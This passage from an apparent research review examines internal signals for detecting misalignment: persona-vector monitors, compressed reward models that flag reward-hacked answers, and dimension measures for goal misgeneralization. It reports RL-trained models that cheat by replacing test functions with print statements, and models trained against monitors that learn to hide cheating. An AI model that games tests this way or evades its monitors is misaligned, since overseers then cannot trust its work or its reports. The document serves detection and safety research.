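A more direct approach is to choose a trait in advance and track it. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil or flattering the user. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues found such directions in 2025 by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to display a trait and when it was prompted to suppress it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can start from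 just a plain-language description of the trait. A developer can then measure how far a model's activations move along the vector during fine-tuning.

These movements are related to behaviour. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found that training data which moved them further along the "evil" vector also made the model express the trait more strongly. Data written in an evil character had a larger effect than incorrect advice. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that persona vectors can also identify, before training, which data will induce a trait.

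A monitor of this kind depends on its directions keeping their meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that they can. Vectors extracted early in the pretraining of an OLMo-3 model still changed the expression of the same traits when the researchers added them to the activations of the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor from seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted the directions once, from the model before fine-tuning. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint and averaged the activations $h$ over the prompts. The reading for trait $t$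 at checkpoint $k$ is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar h^{(0)}$ is the average before fine-tuning. For each model, they fitted a formula that turns the seven readings into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, using four data sets on which they had also measured the actual rate. The alarm goes off when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

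Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three other data sets and four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came by the checkpoint where the actual rate passed 6%. This test is more serious than those of most grokking forecasts, because they set the rule on some data sets and then applied it to others.

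The negative controls in that test were fairly easy because they hardly moved the activations. They came from a data set of number sequences with sinister associations, which was supposed to cause misalignment but did not. In a harder comparison on another data set, harmless fine-tuning also moved the activations substantially. Dangerous runs could still be distinguished from harmless ones by the pattern across the seven traits, but not by the overall amount of movement alone. For example, two runs of LLaMA 3.1 8B on different data sets moved equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

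The monitor's reliability also depends on the training method. With adapters, the amount of movement along the main axis generally separated dangerous from harmless runs of the same model. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the movement levelled off by step 10 and no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. They advise recalibrating the monitor when the training method changes, which requires new measurements of behaviour.

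Dimension measures could miss what this monitor detects. The monitor tracks the mean of the representations, which spectral measures subtract first. If fine-tuning shifted every representation by the same amount in the "power-seeking" direction, the covariance matrix and the distances between neighbours would not change, so RankMe, the participation ratio and TwoNN would all keep the same values. In practice, fine-tuning shifts representations unequally, so these measures may well change, but the size of that change need not reflect the trait.

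Nghiem and colleagues found that the changes from fine-tuning were low-dimensional. One axis, along which harmlessness and helpfulness fell and power-seeking rose, accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the seven readings across their calibration runs. This axis describes how fine-tuned models differ from their starting points, so it isn't evidence that any one model's representations compressed. Harmless fine-tuning could also move a model along nearly the same axis.

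Interventions suggest that persona directions contribute to misalignment as well as track it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a run in which removing the activations' component along a persona direction throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. But in another experiment the paper discusses, pushing activations away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. A likely reason is that the weights learned to counteract the push, and this correction remained after the push stopped. The opposite technique is to add the persona vector during training, so that the weights don't need to change to produce the same shift. A direction that works well for monitoring can therefore still cause harm if a developer carelessly uses it to control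 the model.

### Outliers in a compressed reward model

In reinforcement learning, the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. These flaws often come from the reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score answers. If it overrates long or cautious answers, for instance, the language model can get high scores by padding its answers or refusing too often.

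Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses its representation of each answer. It maximizes

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $X$ is the pair of answers being compared, $S$ its compressed representation, $Y$ the human preference, and $I$ the information that two quantities share. This builds the information bottleneck principle into training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes information that does not help to predict the preference.

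Reward-hacked answers turned out to be outliers in this compressed space. Miao and colleagues compared each answer $s$ with answers from the model before reinforcement learning, whose representations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They used the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

which measures distance in units of the normal variation in each direction. Suppose the earlier answers have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.2 along another. A new answer one unit from the mean has a distance of 0.5 if it lies along the first direction and 5 if it lies along the second. If the earlier answers follow a normal distribution in these two dimensions, only 1% of them lie further than 3.03 from the mean, so a test at that level flags the second answer but not the first. The share of answers that such a test flags gives a running estimate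 of how much reward hacking is taking place.

The pattern held across 15 data sets and four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Miao and colleagues did not find it in a standard reward model, so it seems to depend on the compression. They used GPT-4 to identify hacked answers by looking for common signs of reward hacking, so it is unclear how well the test detects unfamiliar kinds. The test could also flag good answers that are unusual.

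The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, and the Mahalanobis distance, used in the outlier test, are computed from the same covariance matrix. The participation ratio depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, whereas the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive to unusual values along directions that normally vary little. A few hacked answers can therefore be clear outliers without changing the participation ratio much.

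### Movement along a shortcut direction

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for signs of reward hacking inside the language model. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on LeetCode programming problems. The models earned most of their reward by passing tests, and were allowed to rewrite the function that ran those tests.

Both models learned to cheat in three phases. In roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but kept checks that their own programs failed. They then went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded. After about step 25, they began to replace the tests with lines that only printed a message, and this soon became the main strategy. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, successful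 cheating began sooner, which suggests that the models returned to cheating because honest attempts received too little reward.

To find a "shortcut" direction, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker gamed a measure or did the job properly. One pair was about closing support tickets without fixing the problems, and none involved programming. The direction is the average difference in activations between the two sentences, taken over 60 pairs. They used the same method to extract directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

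The shortcut direction hardly changed during training. Wu and Tang extracted it separately from the original model, from a model trained without access to the tests, and from one that had learned to cheat. The cosine between the original direction and each later one was at least 0.99. The model's activations did shift along the direction. Their average score rose with the rate of cheating and stayed flat in the runs without access to the tests. The scores for deception and awareness of evaluation followed cheating less closely.

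The shortcut score also identified individual attempts that cheated. When a random attempt that cheated was compared with a random one that did not, the cheating attempt had the higher score 97.0% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style separated the two only 51% to 57% of the time, where chance gives 50%. However, the score rose together with cheating, so this is evidence that it can detect cheating, not that it can warn of it in advance. Searching the model's programs for rewritten tests would have worked as well here. The score would be more useful for hacks that are harder to see in the text, which the experiment did not include.

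Wu and Tang then reduced the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores. This cut the rate of cheating after training from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini-instruct and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A penalty based on another language model's judgement of each attempt was somewhat less effective, with cheating rates of 31.6% and 23.6%, respectively.

A dimension measure would respond to these changes in a confusing way. Suppose a share $q$ of attempts cheat, and that cheating raises the shortcut score by $m$. The difference between the two kinds of attempt then adds a variance of

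$$q(1-q)\,m^2$$

along the shortcut direction. This is largest when half of the attempts cheat and zero both when none do and when all do. As cheating spread from no attempts to all of them, the extra variance would appear and then vanish again, while the average score would rise by $m$.

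## Whether dimension could reveal a wrongly learned goal

The CoinRun agent that runs to the end of every level has generalized, but it learned a proxy goal. A signal that separates memorization from generalization would therefore not reveal the problem. To reveal it, a dimension measure would have to distinguish between two goals that both fit the training data.

At most, a dimension measure could show that two agents probably have different goals. It could not show that either goal is wrong, because that depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer had wanted an agent that runs to the end of the level, the same weights and representations would count as a success.

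### Two features that coincide in training

A simplified illustration shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent's last hidden layer represents only two features, the position of the coin and the position of the level's end, each with a variance of 1. If their correlation across levels is $r$, the covariance matrix has eigenvalues $1+r$ and $1-r$, and the participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{2^2}{(1+r)^2 + (1-r)^2} = \frac{2}{1+r^2}$$

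Suppose also that the coin is at the end of most levels and in a random place in the rest. If random placement leaves the mean and variance of the coin's position unchanged, the correlation is 1 minus the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. The last column of the table adds 18 independent features, each with a variance of 1, which could represent things such as enemies and obstacles.

| Levels with a random coin | Correlation | PR, two features | PR, with 18 others |
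|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 18.18 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1.02 | 18.25 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.105 | 18.50 |
| All | 0 | 2 | 20 |

In the illustration, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels raises the participation ratio by only 2%, or by 0.4% when the layer also represents other things. The same share of levels was enough to greatly improve the real CoinRun agent, so rare episodes that could determine which goal the agent learns barely change the participation ratio. Effective rank computed from singular values would rise more, from 1 to 1.36 with the two features alone, but noise in other weak directions would raise it just as easily.

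These figures are for an agent that represents both features, and they depend only on how often the features differ, not on which one the agent pursues. Two such agents could have identical hidden layers but different readouts, so that one heads for the coin and the other for the end. An agent that represents only the coin has a participation ratio of 1, and so does an agent that represents only the end.

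Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe goals that differ in a similarly arbitrary way. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, changing only the random seed, and then offered each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line and others the gem, and most still navigated well. Yellow in a digital image is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect the yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can also detect the green line, but one that relies on the red channel can detect only the gem.

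In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its preference between a red line and a yellow gem, so the colour channel accounts for much of the behaviour but not all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not measure dimension, but there is no obvious reason detecting red should take more directions than detecting green.

### When the intended feature is missing

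A dimension measure is more likely to reveal a wrongly learned goal if training discards the intended feature. On levels where the coin and the end vary independently, an agent that represents both would have a participation ratio of 2 in the two-feature illustration, and an agent that represents only the end would have a ratio of 1.

There is some evidence that this happens in CoinRun. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent could ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on such levels. With one set of methods, it asked when it was unsure which action to take, which happened mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. With another, it asked when an anomaly detector flagged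 the representation in its second-to-last layer as unusual. Neither approach clearly beat asking at random moments.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the new levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the raw image and the other only the agent's representation. The controller with the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller with the agent's representation called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mainly near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation does not capture the coin at all.

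This evidence is indirect. Both controllers performed far better than the earlier methods, so the second may not have used information about the coin because relying on ledges worked well enough. Training a probe to predict the coin's position from the representation would test this more directly. An earlier layer could also contain information about the coin.

A different agent from the same original research kept the intended feature and still misgeneralized. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied this agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It was trained to reach cheese that was always somewhere in the five-by-five-cell square at the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations that each respond to one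 kind of pattern) tracked the cheese.

These channels also affected what the agent did. Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze.

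The difference from CoinRun may come from the training levels. The cheese moved within its corner region, so the agent needed its exact position to collect the reward, while the CoinRun agent could ignore the coin. An intended feature is therefore most likely to disappear when training never requires it. Shah and colleagues describe the opposite case, a grid world where agents earn reward for apples and collect shields to protect themselves from monsters. An agent trained on short episodes, when monsters are almost always around, keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone. It was rewarded for apples and never for shields, so the information that distinguishes the two goals was available throughout training.

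Low dimension in a reinforcement learning agent can have other causes. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) found that on Atari games where agents fell short of human performance, higher feature rank went with higher scores, and agents whose representations had collapsed made no progress. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared five agents across 60 Atari games and found that better performance typically went with lower effective dimension. The two papers used different measures and neither examined goals, but they show that there is no standard value to compare an agent's dimension against to detect a missing feature.

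### What an internal measure could add to a behavioural test

On ordinary training levels, the coin is at the end of the level, so the participation ratio of the two position features is 1 whichever of them the agent represents. The ratio can reveal that an agent doesn't represent the coin only on levels where the coin is away from the end. A developer who has such levels could run the agent on them and see where it goes. That test is easier to interpret, and it also detects agents that represent the coin but ignore it.

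An internal measure could still help when behavioural tests are impractical or unreliable. A behavioural test may require long episodes, or actions that are dangerous outside a simulator, whereas computing representations requires only a set of inputs. Developers may be unable to judge the behaviour, for example when no one can tell which of two long answers serves the intended goal. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test, although its representations could change too.

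Dimension could also help researchers decide when to run resource-intensive behavioural tests. A sudden change in dimension at one checkpoint would be a reason to test there instead of at every checkpoint. For this use, dimension only needs to change when the goal does, even if it can't identify the goal.

Checking what the representation responds to is probably more useful for finding unsuspected proxies than counting directions. A developer could move or recolour many objects in the input, one at a time, and record how much the representation changes. If moving the coin has no effect, the developer learns that a feature is missing and which one it is. A probe is simpler for a feature the developer already suspects. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to reconstruct a grid world from a language model agent's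 activations. The probes recovered 83–99% of goal cells but also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. Linear probes did much worse than nonlinear ones, so a failed linear probe does not prove that a feature is missing.

### A change of goal in the loss landscape

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the dimension of activations distinguishes agents with different learned goals. The closest is in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, where Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) measured the complexity of the weights instead. They trained agents to find cheese on an open 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in a random cell in 60% of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest.

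Their measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), describes how precisely the weights have to be set for the agent to perform as it does. To estimate it, Elliott and colleagues repeatedly perturbed the weights near a checkpoint $w^*$ and computed

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\left(\overline{G(w)} - G(w^*)\right)$$

where $G$ is regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, the bar is an average over the perturbed weights, and $n\beta$ was set to 1,000. An LLC of 28 therefore means that the perturbations raised regret by 0.028 on average.

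Training moved through up to three phases, and the LLC rose sharply at each transition. The averages come from 25 runs.

| Phase | Behaviour | Average LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 |

An agent whose training stopped in the second phase would have a proxy goal. In modular addition, the general solution is simpler than memorizing, but here the intended goal was more complex than the proxy. So even if a dimension measure tracked complexity perfectly, a low value would not show that the agent had learned the intended goal.

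Elliott and colleagues also explain why a learner might stay with the proxy. In their idealized model of learning, a simpler policy wins over one with lower regret as long as

$$\delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\ln n}\,\delta G$$

where $\delta\lambda$ is the difference in LLC, $\delta G$ the difference in regret and $n$ the number of episodes seen. The average LLCs of the second and third phases differ by about 203. If ignoring the cheese costs 0.01 in regret, the ideal learner would switch to the intended goal after about 250,000 episodes. If it costs 0.001, because levels that separate the goals are ten times rarer, the switch would take about 3 million. The theory has not been shown to describe ordinary training, so these figures are only an illustration.

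Elliott and colleagues report the result most relevant to monitoring in an appendix. They recomputed the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third phases are both optimal, so regret does not distinguish them. The transition between the phases still often appeared as a spike or a sudden change of slope. This is some evidence that a measurement can detect a change from one goal to another even on levels that do not separate the two.

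But the estimates were much noisier than before, both within and between runs, and the experiment included no rule for when to raise an alarm. Training also included many levels that did separate the goals, and those levels caused the change. An agent trained without such levels might learn the proxy without any transition to detect. The method also requires a lot of computation. With the published settings, one estimate uses 5 chains of 6,000 steps and 4,800 levels per step, or 144 million levels, while RankMe needs only tens of thousands of inputs.

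### Predicting goals and choosing levels

Other methods get information about goals from behaviour or reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict an agent's goals from its training sequence. They trained 298 agents, in one or two stages, to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar, with 100 episodes per pair.

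The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young fitted one score per object to each agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This figure measures how coherent the preferences are. Predicting them from the training sequence alone is harder.

Brown and Young replaced the network with ten numbers, one value for each colour and shape, and simulated training on those. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and each stage of training raises the target object's value to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross adds 2 to red and 2 to cross. A red diamond is then already worth 2, so a second stage of training on it adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. Red is now worth 3, cross 2 and diamond 1, so the simulated agent would prefer a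 red cross, worth 5, to the red diamond it was last trained on, worth 4.

The real agents showed both effects in this example: they kept values from the first stage, and a feature they already valued made new ones harder to learn. The full model also lets some features be learned faster than others, with 57 fitted settings shared by all agents. It predicted preferences better than a version that considered only the last stage, but only slightly better than one that ignored the order of the stages. A model fitted on one-stage training also worked for two-stage training. The main limits are that Brown and Young tested one kind of network on one kind of maze, with one seed per training sequence, and that the method needs a list of relevant features. It could not predict a proxy based on a feature missing from the list.

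*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) made a similar forecast for reward hacking in language models that learn to write code, predicting the step at which at least half of the sampled attempts would cheat. Its simulator tracks the probability that each task produces a correct, cheating or other attempt. After being fitted on ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, the simulator predicted the typical onset for eight unseen training recipes on a model with 4 billion weights. Its error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. The method requires a detector for the cheating, but it is a baseline that an internal signal would have to beat.

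*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tries to change the learned goal rather than predict it, by training on levels where the agent's regret (the gap between its return and the best possible return) is high. Suppose that 1% of levels separate the cheese from the corner, and that an agent heading for the corner earns 0 on them instead of 1. Its average return is only 0.01 below the best possible, so ordinary training may stop there. But an adversary that selects levels by regret can select only from that 1%, which raises the agent's regret to 1. The paper proves that a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest achievable also comes within that margin of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

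The experiments used three maze tasks and varied the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, from 0.001% to 10%. With random sampling, agents learned the proxy until that share reached about 10% on two tasks and 1% on the third. The strongest regret-based method, which edits promising levels and calculates regret exactly, avoided the proxy at every share tested. But exact regret is rarely available outside simple games. When the same method estimated regret from the best return achieved so far, it did worse than random sampling on a task with keys and chests, because agents seldom achieved a high return on the distinguishing levels by chance.

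This approach is attractive because the developer does not need to know the proxy in advance. The method needs a correct reward on unusual levels and a way to produce those levels. When no training level separated the proxy from the intended goal, it worked only if its edits could create levels that did. An unexplained change in a dimension measure could at best prompt a developer to widen the range of levels, but it would not supply the reward that corrects the goal.

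### Alarms for rare failures

Even an accurate alarm is mostly wrong when the failure is rare. Suppose that 1% of training runs produce a wrong goal, and that an alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 go wrong and the alarm catches 9. It also goes off in 99 of the 990 sound runs, so the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{9}{9+99} = 8.3\%$$

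The false-alarm rate matters most here. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could raise an alarm in at most 0.9% of sound runs. That limit applies to the whole run, and false alarms add up across checkpoints. If each of 20 checkpoints has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 88% of sound runs will have at least one.

Some failures may occur in far fewer than 1% of runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. One of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. At that failure rate, fewer than 2% of the alarms in the example would be correct. If half of all runs went wrong, as could happen when training levels barely distinguish between the goals, 90% would be correct.

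An alarm that is right 8.3% of the time can still save effort. The developer could run a thorough test on the 108 flagged runs instead of all 1,000 and find 9 of the 10 failures. This is worthwhile if the thorough test takes a lot of work. If it takes little work, the developer should test all 1,000 runs and find the tenth failure too.

### Training against the signal

A signal that works while researchers only observe it may stop working once training rewards the model for scoring well on it. Deng and colleagues warn that adding a cheating detector to the reward can teach a model to hide its cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that some runs trained against a monitor degenerated until they solved fewer than half as many problems as the original model, which the paper counts as a way of hacking the monitor.

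A training target based on dimension would be especially easy to meet without changing the goal. A network can raise its participation ratio by adding noise, or lower it by stretching one direction that the next layer shrinks again. Neither change makes the agent pursue the coin. A penalty tied to a specific feature has a better chance of changing the goal, and Wu and Tang reduced cheating by penalizing movement along a shortcut direction. But they could measure cheating separately, which is how they knew the penalty had worked.

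Developers can also optimize against a signal without adding it to the reward. If they discard every run that the signal flags and start again with a new seed, they will eventually keep a run that passes, whether or not its goal is right. They can avoid most of this problem by using the signal only to trigger behavioural tests, and then using the test results to decide whether to keep the run.

### The missing experiment

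A direct test is feasible with small agents. Each agent in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes took about 40 minutes of GPU time, so 600 agents would take about 400 GPU hours, compared with the about 9,000 that Deng and colleagues used for their 325 runs.

The agents could train on a coin-and-end task with the coin placed randomly in, for instance, 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% or 100% of levels, with 100 seeds for each share. The useful comparisons are between agents trained with the same share, because more coin variation should change both the goal and the dimension. A correlation across all 600 agents could therefore arise even if dimension carried no information about any particular agent's goal. Researchers should first run a pilot study to find a share at which some agents learn to reach the coin and others learn to reach the end, then use that share for most of the runs.

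At every checkpoint, the researchers would record the participation ratio, effective rank and intrinsic dimension of several layers on two fixed sets of inputs. One set would contain ordinary training levels, and the other would contain levels with randomly placed coins. They would store their predictions from these measurements before anyone ran the agents on the test levels. They would then label each agent by whether it went to the coin or the end of the level, and set aside agents that did neither competently.

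Researchers would have to fix the alarm rule in advance on one group of seeds, then apply it unchanged to the other seeds and to a second task. The event the alarm is meant to detect can also be defined in advance, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted known biases in a language model that graded answers, and combined 12 thresholds chosen beforehand to date the start of reward hacking. Reward hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of their eight settings and never began in the other two, which can serve as negative controls. In the coin experiment, the negative controls would be the agents that learned to reach the coin. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% would take at least 59 such agents with no false alarms.

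Two further controls would make the result easier to interpret. Some levels should contain a second movable object unrelated to the reward. An agent is right to ignore this object, so a useful signal must distinguish that from ignoring the coin. The researchers should also compare dimension with predictors that take less compute or are more direct, including the training return, the size of the weights, a probe for the coin's position and a behavioural test on ten levels.

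If dimension predicted the goal only when measured on levels with randomly placed coins, it would be worth using only if it predicted better than the agent's behaviour on those ten levels. Predicting the goal from dimension on ordinary training levels, among agents that differed only in their seeds, would be much more valuable, because a developer could do it without having thought of the proxy.
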